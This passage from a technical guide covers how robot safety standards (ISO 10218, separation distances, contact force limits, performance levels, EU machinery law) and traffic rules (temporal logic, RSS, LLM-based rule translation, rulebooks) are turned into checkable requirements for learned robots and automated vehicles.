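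The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative. It contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, though the same arm could carry either.

The risk assessment covers the task program. A learned policy that decides how the arm moves does the job of a task program, so retraining it changes something that was assessed. If the robot is retrained at every product change, the integrator must either set limits that hold for any policy or reassess the application each time.

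The next step after the assessment is choosing protective measures. ISO 12100 puts removing the hazard by design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. A fence is usually the simplest measure where nobody needs to enter. Where people and robots share the space, Part 2 describes hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm by hand; speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it; and power and force limiting, which allows contact below set limits. The 2011 edition only named its methods briefly.

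The details came from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that integrators used alongside the old standard. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2, but not all are equally binding. Hartmann and colleagues report that the separation distance formula is in a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The table of force and pressure limits is in an informative annex, which gives guidance. The main text refers to that table, so an integrator who uses other limits should expect to justify them.

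### The distance a robot must keep

Speed and separation monitoring turns "keep clear of people" into a sum of distances. With the terms that *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* takes from ISO/TS 15066, and constant speeds for the person and the robot, it is

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h throughout the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's stopping time T_s. The robot continues at speed v_r during the reaction time, then travels the distance S_s while stopping. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, the integrator uses 1.6 m/s, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*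 (2021) notes.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot moves at 1 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and the allowances add up to 0.30 metres. The person, moving at 1.6 m/s, covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts braking. The total is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

A policy that moves faster has to keep a larger distance. The table assumes that the arm brakes equally hard from every speed.

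| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel during reaction | Stopping distance | Allowances | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.34 m | 0.30 m | 1.67 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 2.22 m |

Raising the robot's speed from 1 to 2 m/s adds 1.03 metres to the required separation distance. Nearly half of that is the extra distance a person can walk while the robot takes longer to brake. If an operator normally stands 1.4 metres from the arm, a policy that moves at 1 m/s can work without interruption. A policy that learned to move at 1.5 m/s in a simulator without people would trigger the protection whenever the operator is in place, and might produce less as a result.

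The rule also works in the other direction, as a speed limit that depends on the current distance d. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard form, where a is the robot's deceleration and C now holds all the allowances:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a T_r - v_h$$

With their values (a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and an allowance of 0.25 metres), the robot may approach a person at up to 1.41 m/s from two metres away and up to 0.56 m/s from one metre. It must have stopped by the time it is 0.49 metres away.

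This limit can slow the robot's work considerably. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, a controller with it moved at 15 per cent of its planned pace on average and completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task. Another controller, which used the person's measured acceleration and could swerve off its path, completed 994 rounds. Some of the increase came from swerving, which Parma and colleagues warn could drive the arm into fixed equipment or confuse the operator.

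Better sensing can also reduce the distance needed between the robot and people. Industrial cells usually have a light curtain, which stops the robot as soon as anyone crosses it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can work about 0.2 metres from a person with methods that continuously track the person and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be. However, safety then depends on the tracking.

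Mistakes in applying the formula tend to make the distance too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates the distance for a UR10e arm at 5 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres, and gets 0.236 metres before allowances for the sensor. The stopping time and stopping distance are inconsistent, because braking steadily from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds takes 0.25 metres. Using that figure brings the total to about 0.44 metres. The example's reaction time is two cycles of the robot's controller, or 4 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect the person.

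The protective distance runs from the person to the robot's nearest hazardous moving part, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a protective distance of about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm, but compares it with the distance from the person to the robot's base. The UR3 can reach half a metre, so an outstretched arm could be only 0.3 metres from the person when the stop begins. A test with the arm folded would not reveal this problem.

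Stopping time and distance depend on load and posture as well as speed. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 requires manufacturers to measure them at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension, unless the robot has a safety function that limits its stopping time or distance. Such a function is particularly useful with a learned policy because it fixes T_s or S_s in advance, so retraining cannot increase them.

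### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting starts from the opposite assumption, that the robot will sometimes touch someone. The limits depend on the part of the body and on the kind of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the robot strikes a part that can recoil. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 places on the body, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the values. Among its force limits are these:

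| Body region | Clamping | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value given |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

For scale, holding up a 14-kilogram weight takes about 140 newtons. The doubling for brief contact agrees with *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, where the pain threshold for impact is typically about twice the threshold for pinching or clamping. Pressure has separate limits because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. ISO/TS 15066 also rules out sharp contact shapes on the robot, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

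A controller needs a speed limit, since it can't know the force of a collision before it happens. The specification treats the collision as two masses joined by a spring, an approach that *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* describes. The robot's effective mass is m_r, the body part's is m_h, and the spring has the stiffness k of the soft tissue. Setting the energy of the impact equal to the energy the spring stores at the force limit F gives

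$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

ISO/TS 15066 models the abdomen with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may strike it at up to 0.78 m/s, and one of 5 kilograms at up to 1.04 m/s. The arm's effective mass changes with its posture, so a policy can break the limit by choosing a different posture at the same speed. A single speed limit for the whole task has to be set for the worst posture the policy could adopt. If a table stands behind the worker, the clamping limit also applies, so the requirement has to account for the furniture around the worker.

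The limits are based on studies of pain, and the evidence is not fully settled. ISO/TS 15066 requires that contact not exceed the onset of pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that its volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits, but reached the most pain they could bear above them. The study used the third quartile of the measured thresholds as its representative value, and says the specification does the same. Three quarters of the volunteers would feel pain at or below such a value. A robot that meets the limits may therefore still hurt many of the people it touches, so workers' representatives have good grounds to ask for a safety margin.

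Part 2 requires contact forces and pressures to be measured for these applications. With a fixed program, the integrator can measure at the worst points on the path, but a learned policy may take a different path each time. Simulation could narrow down where to measure, as Hartmann and colleagues suggest for collaborative applications in general. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* calculates the peak force and pressure of a blow to the forehead from a UR5 arm at each point on a given path. Its tissue data came from a pig, so a result close to the limit would still need a physical test.

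### How reliable the protection must be

The list also has to state how reliable each safety function must be, because a separation distance can't protect anyone if the sensor fails. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect people.

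| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now requires level d for most robots and level b for a new class of small robots, Class I. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. It must meet all three limits, so a light arm whose policy needs 300 mm/s is classed with the larger robots. Part 2 sets minimum levels for individual safety functions in the finished application.

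Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a network which detects people meets this rate, an engineer would need about three million hours of testing with no failures. That is equivalent to 342 robots running day and night for a year, and the engineer would have to start the test again after retraining the network.

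Engineers calculate the failure rate of conventional safety equipment from data on its components, which wear out or break at random. They control software errors through the development process, with a written specification, reviews and tests at each stage. Neither method suits a neural network well. The network can fail to detect a crouching person even when its hardware is working, and it will fail every time it processes the same image. Reviewers also can't trace the requirement "detect a crouching person" to particular weights in the network, as they could to lines of code.

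Timing is another obstacle. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction time in the separation formula has to include worst-case execution times and the effects of hardware faults. Suppose a network usually takes 30 milliseconds to process an image but occasionally takes 200. If the person and the robot are closing at 2.6 m/s, they move 0.44 metres closer during the extra delay, so the integrator has to add that distance to the required separation permanently. The same study omits the robot's stopping distance from its formula because its framework aims to slow the robot so that it never needs to stop, which leaves no margin if the robot does have to stop.

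Developers often avoid the problem by letting the network choose the robot's movements while a certified safety controller enforces the distance and speed limits. The requirements list should then assign each limit to that controller, not to the network.

### What European law says about learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It requires an independent assessment body to examine any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", even if the maker has followed every relevant standard. When a system of this kind is built into a machine, the requirement applies only to that system, not to the rest of the machine.

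A network that detects people and slows the robot could fall under this rule, because it performs a safety function. A policy that only controls how the robot picks up a tablet normally would not, if something else protects the operator. The wording is less clear about a network that learned from data but does not change after delivery. A maker who plans to avoid the assessment by arguing that such a network is not "self-evolving" should get the authority's view in writing before designing the product around that argument.

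Some of the regulation's other requirements can go straight into the list. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be correctable at all times. For software that performs safety functions, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. For a robot that learns on the factory floor, this means assessing the range of behaviour that learning could produce as well as the policy it is delivered with.

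The EU's AI Act overlaps with these rules. As adopted in 2024, it classed an AI system as high-risk if the system was a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws and the product needed an outside assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to August 2028 for AI built into products and December 2027 for other systems. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply first, whatever the AI Act later adds for machinery. The list should record which law each duty comes from, since the dates and the division between the laws can change again.

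### Robots that drive and walk

ISO 10218 is best suited to an arm bolted to the floor. When an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile platform, Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of mobility, so the requirements for driving have to come from elsewhere, such as ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks.

Formulas for mobile robots need the same scrutiny as those for arms. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calculates the clearance a robot needs by adding the distance travelled during the reaction time, the braking distance v²/2a and a margin. For a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the sum is 0.95 metres. That is enough for a stationary pallet, but the formula has no term for a person walking towards the robot. A worker covers 1.6 metres in the one second the robot takes to react and stop, so the clearance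 should be 2.55 metres.

Stopping safely is harder for legged robots, including humanoids. A humanoid that loses power falls over, whereas most arms are safe once the power is cut and the brakes are applied, as the protective measures for arms assume. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone 1.7 metres away, so the 1.19 metres from the earlier example would become at least 2.89, without counting how far the person walks during the fall. "Stop when a person comes near" is therefore an incomplete requirement for such a robot. It also needs to cover whether the robot should stand still while balancing, kneel or step back, and how reliable the balancing must be, since the motors and software that keep the robot upright also protect the worker.

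ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is in force, an integrator can take the contact limits for the robot's arms from ISO 10218, but has to derive the requirements for falls from the risk assessment. Those requirements have to cover falls on stairs, on wet floors and while carrying a load, as well as the risk to a worker who instinctively tries to catch the robot.

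## Translating a written rule into a formula that a computer can check

Someone has to turn each listed requirement into a specification that a program can check. Much of this is already done in the standards for factory robots, which give the separation distance as an equation. Traffic law is mostly written in sentences for drivers and judges. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that these sentences are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases despite a lack of evidence. An automated car records the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, so engineers can hold it to a much more exact version of a rule, if people can agree on one.

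### From the sentence to the formula

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules for German motorways. For each rule, they collected the relevant parts of the German Road Traffic Regulation and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, and advice from lawyers. They then rewrote the rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could still check. Next, they defined its predicates, the yes-or-no statements that make up the rule, and combined them into a formula that matched the rewritten sentence. Finally, they ran the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

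Section 4(1) of the German regulation requires drivers, roughly, to stay far enough back that they can stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It also restricts when the vehicle in front may brake hard, so it yields two rules. The rewritten distance rule applies to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, with an exception for cut-ins. If another vehicle moves into the gap, the car behind has a fixed time from the start of that manoeuvre to restore a safe distance. The team chose three seconds for the evaluation, since the paragraph doesn't give a value.

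The sentence now has four predicates: the other vehicle is in the same lane, it is in front, it is cutting in, and the car keeps a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates the task of putting such statements into logical form from that of deciding what each one measures. The second task is easy to underestimate. Maierhofer and colleagues count two vehicles as being in the same lane if their outlines touch any common lane, so a truck that straddles a line is in both lanes, and a car that overlaps a lane by five centimetres is in that lane. Lawyers should therefore review the definitions as well as the rewritten sentence. Other rules reuse the same predicates, so a mistake in "same lane" also affects the rules on congestion and unnecessary braking.

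### One rule in three temporal logics

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or within a stated time. Its simplest common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). The main ones are G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Without its exception, the following rule in LTL is

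$$G\,(\text{same lane} \land \text{in front} \Rightarrow \text{safe distance})$$

At every step of the recording, if another vehicle is in the same lane and ahead of the car, the car must keep a safe distance from it. A program checks this for each vehicle within sensor range.

LTL puts events in order but doesn't measure the time between them. An engineer could write in LTL that the car must eventually restore the distance after a cut-in, but a car that tailgated for ten minutes before dropping back would then comply. Metric temporal logic (MTL) solves this by attaching time intervals to the operators. Maierhofer and colleagues use it for the full rule:

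$$G\big(\text{same lane} \land \text{in front} \land \lnot O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in} \land P(\lnot\,\text{cut-in})) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

Here P means "at the previous step" and O with the interval [0,3] means "at some time in the last three seconds". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but wasn't at the previous step. For three seconds after that, the condition to the left of the arrow is false, so the duty to keep the distance is suspended.

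Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measured quantities. The predicate "safe distance" becomes the inequality gap(t) − d_safe(t) > 0, where both terms can change over time. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, found that STL was the preferred logic for road rules in the work they reviewed. One of STL's main advantages is that the inequality gives the margin by which the requirement is met or violated, as well as a yes or no.

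### The distance that the rule requires

All of these formulas need a definition of the safe distance. Maierhofer and colleagues take the follower's braking distance, subtract that of the vehicle in front, and add the distance the follower covers during its reaction time. In their evaluation, the follower brakes at 10 m/s², the vehicle in front brakes at 10.5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), this gives 31.3 − 29.8 + 7.5 = 9 metres. German drivers learn to keep half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 45 metres at this speed. The formula follows the wording of the law, but its parameters suit a machine that reacts very quickly on dry asphalt. Even so, only 62.9 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied with the formula.

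Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, makes more cautious assumptions about the following vehicle. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. The model formalises five common-sense rules about hitting someone from behind, reckless cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding a crash when one can. It applies to any driving policy, whether or not the policy was learned.

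The rule against hitting someone from behind leads to a distance as follows. The car in front travels at speed v_f and suddenly brakes at no more than b_f. The follower travels at v_r and needs a response time T, during which, at worst, it is still accelerating at a. It therefore covers v_r T + ½aT² before braking and reaches the speed v_r + aT. From there it brakes at b_r or harder and needs at most (v_r + aT)²/2b_r to stop. The car in front stops after v_f²/2b_f, so the gap has to cover the difference:

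$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2} a T^2 + \frac{(v_r + aT)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}\right)$$

Comparing the two stopping points is enough when b_r is smaller than b_f. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second response time, and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the result depends on how hard the follower then brakes.

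| Part of the distance | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel during the response | 26.0 m | 26.0 m |
| Follower's braking distance from 27 m/s | 91.1 m | 60.8 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
| Distance to keep | 78.1 m | 47.7 m |

A car that follows at a steady 60 metres breaks the rule in the first column by 18 metres and satisfies the rule in the second with 12 metres to spare. The written sentence, the logic and the recording are the same in both cases, so the different results come only from b_r. Whenever the gap is too short, RSS also requires the follower to brake at b_r or harder once the response time is over. A developer who assumes 6 m/s² therefore gets a shorter required distance but commits the car to harder braking after a cut-in.

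Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower which responds in this way never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The guarantee still depends on the developer choosing a value of b_f that the car in front won't exceed. If that car brakes at 9 m/s² when the developer assumed 8, the follower needs 52 metres, and one that kept 47.7 will hit it. If the developer assumes that the car in front could stop instantly, the distance rises to 87 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could no longer flow normally. They argue that regulation should set the parameters, since these define what each driver may assume about the others. Mobileye would benefit from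 agreed values, which would help it show that a crash was someone else's fault, but the argument is a good one because each manufacturer would otherwise decide how much risk its cars impose on other people.

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a developer's safety model must include in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how long another road user takes to respond. It doesn't set the values of these assumptions or require RSS or any other specific model. Two developers could both follow the standard while one assumes that the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the other assumes 6. If the following car brakes at 4 m/s², the first developer's model would require a gap of 78 metres and the second's 65. An assessor who reads that a system conforms to IEEE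 2846 should still ask for the assumed values and the data behind them.

### Measuring how far a recording is from breaking the rule

Robustness is a number that is positive if a recording satisfies a rule and negative if it breaks the rule, and its size is the margin. For the inequality in the following rule, the robustness at each step is the gap minus the required distance. "Always" takes the smallest value in the recording, because one failure breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one success is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

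Suppose that the required distance stays at 47.7 metres over four steps.

| Step | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 m | +4.3 m |
| 2 | 49 m | +1.3 m |
| 3 | 46 m | −1.7 m |
| 4 | 50 m | +2.3 m |

The recording's robustness is its smallest margin, −1.7 metres, which means the car broke the rule by 1.7 metres at the third step. If the other car had begun to cut in less than three seconds before that step, the exception would have applied and the step would not have counted as a violation.

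Engineers use robustness to find the test runs that came closest to failure, and some also use it as a training reward, but it has drawbacks. Only the worst moment counts, so a car that keeps a 46-metre gap for an hour gets the same −1.7 as one whose gap briefly drops to 46 metres. If the sensor measures the gap to within two metres, neither the −1.7 at step 3 nor the +1.3 at step 2 is conclusive. Rules that combine different quantities need scaling, because being 1.7 metres too close and driving 1.7 m/s too fast would otherwise count as equally bad. A predicate such as "the bus has its stop arm out" has no natural margin.

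### Rules for junctions

Lanes and distances describe most of what matters on a motorway, but junction rules also concern which pieces of road are free. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) deals with the UK Highway Code's junction rules, numbers 170 to 183. One of them requires drivers to wait for a safe gap before moving off. In linear temporal logic (LTL), "safe gap" is only a proposition, and a separate program has to determine when it is true.

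A spatial logic can describe the gap itself. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), the formula for a car waiting at a junction divides the road ahead into adjacent stretches: the space the car occupies, then free space before the junction, then a gap on the junction large enough for the car. The formula makes the structure of the rule explicit, but the size of the gap still has to come from measurements. If the car needs four seconds to cross and traffic approaches at 50 km/h, an approaching vehicle covers 56 metres in that time, so a gap only slightly longer than the car would be far too small.

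The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal duties, such as giving way to traffic on the main road when emerging across broken white lines, while much of the rest is advice. Starting the formulas for both kinds of rule with "always" hides this difference, so each formula should be labelled with the legal status recorded in the requirements list.

### Translation by language models

Formalising rules by hand is slow and must be repeated when the law changes, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early attempt, TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the German regulation and the Vienna Convention into MTL. Three studies from 2026 report accuracy figures, but each measures something different.

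*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, could translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. With 19 worked examples in its instructions, the model translated 12 rules correctly. It translated 15 correctly when it had no examples but was instructed to work out who must do what, then describe the scene, and only then write the code. This new method failed on one rule that both older methods in the study had translated correctly.

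No method captured the causal link in the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. The model also produced predicates such as "safe distance" without a number, which matches the law but leaves nothing to compute. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with causes and timing, but they still couldn't find the missing number in the text, because the legislators left it out.

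Whole sections of law are harder to translate than single sentences. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into a version of LTL for recordings of finite length. The sections average 273 words, while the sentences in a common benchmark of robot instructions average nine. Four generators, two language models at two settings each, wrote formulas for every section. The four generators' first attempts all had the same meaning for 87 per cent of the benchmark sentences but for only 25 per cent of the Virginia sections.

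After several rounds of correction, the generators converged on formulas for 107 sections. One formula was trivially true, so it could never detect a violation. For each of the other 106, human raters judged whether one sequence of events that the formula rejected really broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84 per cent. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, passing this test is only a necessary condition for a correct translation, so the share of fully correct formulas could be much lower. Much of the inaccuracy came from the vocabulary. Another language model had listed 352 predicates for the whole code, and these often left out distances, speeds and named places. For example, Virginia's section on aggressive driving covers several acts, including speeding and following too closely, but its formula requires only that the car never drive aggressively.

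*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the provisions of Chinese traffic law that apply to a scene and derives written requirements from them, rather than formulas. On a measure of word overlap with human experts' output, where 1 is a perfect match, the system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. Word overlap is a weak test of a legal requirement, since "keep at least 50 metres" and "keep at least 100 metres" differ by only one word. Stronger evidence comes from a driving competition, where the system monitored 20 automated vehicles and detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings by 85 per cent of them. Experts confirmed the results.

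For now, a language model can reasonably write the first draft of a formula, but someone then has to check it. For safety rules, that check needs to be stricter than any of these three.

### Checking that the formula keeps the law's meaning

Most lawyers can't read temporal logic, and even experts find long formulas hard to judge. Concrete cases are easier to judge, so Saha and colleagues look for sequences of events on which two candidate formulas disagree. They convert each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts or rejects a sequence of events. A program can then find the disagreements by subtracting one automaton from another. Language models judge whether the law allows each sequence, and the generators that produced the formulas revise them.

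A project team can use the same method with people as judges. If one engineer includes the cut-in exception in the following-distance rule and another forgets it, the program would produce a case in which a car cuts in and the gap stays too short for two seconds. A lawyer can then say, without looking at either formula, whether the driver behind did anything wrong. The method does not reveal a mistake that both engineers made.

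*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines two established techniques to check formalised traffic rules. Equivalence verification tests whether two formal versions of a rule mean the same, while model checking searches all the states of a model for one that breaks a stated property. Both techniques compare formal objects with each other, so a person still has to confirm that at least one of them matches the law.

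Reviewers should check the behaviour a formula accepts as well as what it rejects. Virginia requires drivers to pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic permits, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula in *NeuroSTAR* expresses the requirement to pull over and stop as "eventually", which Saha and colleagues count as a strength. But a robotaxi could ignore an ambulance, stop at the kerb ten minutes later to let out its passenger, and still satisfy the formula, because it eventually stopped at the edge of the road and no ambulance was approaching by then. Checking one rejected sequence could not reveal this problem. A deadline in MTL would fix it, though someone would have to choose the number of seconds.

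Even careful manual translation can contain mistakes. Maierhofer and colleagues define unnecessary braking with an "if … then": if the car is slowing down, then it is braking too hard for the situation. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so this definition counts a car at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. About 95 per cent of the recorded vehicles passed this rule, so the program that ran the evaluation presumably used "and" instead. A test with one car at constant speed would have exposed the difference between the written definition and the program.

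### Errors that appear only in testing

In a formula, vague words such as "reasonable" and "safe" get their meaning from a parameter, and a bad value can go unnoticed because the formula still runs without an error. Maierhofer and colleagues interpret "impeding traffic" as driving at least 15 m/s below the speed that the road allows or suggests. Under this definition, a car can drive at 80 km/h on a motorway without a speed limit and still comply, and 99.8 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied. Engineers can find such cases by varying the parameter over its plausible range and counting how many recordings change from pass to fail. If many do, the people who set the requirement need to choose the value.

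A missing exception produces violations that cluster in one situation. If the rule on following distance had no exception for cut-ins, a large share of its violations would occur just after another car had moved into the gap, and the drivers behind would mostly be blameless. The total number of violations is little evidence of a faulty formula, since people do break traffic laws. In the evaluation, only 36.6 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied with all eight rules. To find missing exceptions, someone has to sort the violations by situation and review a sample of each group with a lawyer.

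Exceptions can also be too generous. The three-second exception after a cut-in restarts whenever the predicate changes from false to true. If a neighbouring car moves back and forth across the lane line, or the sensor's estimate of its position does, the predicate may change repeatedly and suspend the rule for much longer than three seconds. The recording will then show no violation, so engineers should also log how long each exception was active.

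Some predicates can't be evaluated from sensor data while the car is driving. One of the motorway rules forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the motorway. The formula tests whether that vehicle later joins, which a program can look up in a finished recording but a car can't observe in advance. A simulator hides this problem because it supplies the true state of everything. To find it, engineers can evaluate the formula once with the true state and once with only what the car had perceived by that moment, then compare the results. Where the results differ, they can replace the predicate with one that the car can observe, such as whether the other vehicle's turn signal is on. They can also use a logic that allows for uncertainty, such as the one Mehdipour and colleagues describe, whose predicates require a condition to hold with at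 least a stated probability.

A perfect compliance rate may mean only that the situation a rule covers never arose. In the motorway recordings, every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. However, no vehicle stopped, turned or reversed, and none had occasion to break the emergency-lane rule. The results therefore show that these formulas raised no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a violation. Test reports should state how often each rule's condition was true. If a condition arises in 40 of 1,000 recordings and the car breaks the rule in six of them, the compliance rate is 99.4 per cent over all recordings but 85 per cent where the rule applied. For a condition that never arises, engineers can write a short artificial recording that breaks the rule and confirm that the formula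 rejects it.

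## Ordering rules that conflict and deciding how much violation is acceptable

Formulas that are each correct can still be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the outer 0.7 metres and the car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves at most one metre of clearance within the lane. The specification has three rules: pass cyclists with at least 1.5 metres of clearance, never cross a solid line, and don't hold up traffic. The car can keep any two of them by passing inside the lane, crossing the line by half a metre, or staying behind the cyclist. If all three rules are absolute, the planning software finds no permitted action, and the car falls back on a default that its designers may not have considered.

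The law sometimes specifies when drivers may break a rule. Britain's Highway Code lets them cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less if the road is clear, and an exception like that belongs in the formula. But the law doesn't provide an exception for every case. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle. Few people would find these two lane departures equally acceptable, so a specification has to state which rules take priority over which.

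### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed rule that scores only "broken" or "not broken" treats 46 km/h and 90 km/h in a 45 km/h zone alike, so a car that has to exceed the limit has no reason to keep the excess small. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess, and scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the car can always choose the least bad one.

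The rules also have a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others unranked. (It is strictly a preorder, since two rules may also share a rank.) An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if every rule that x breaks more badly is outweighed by a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly:

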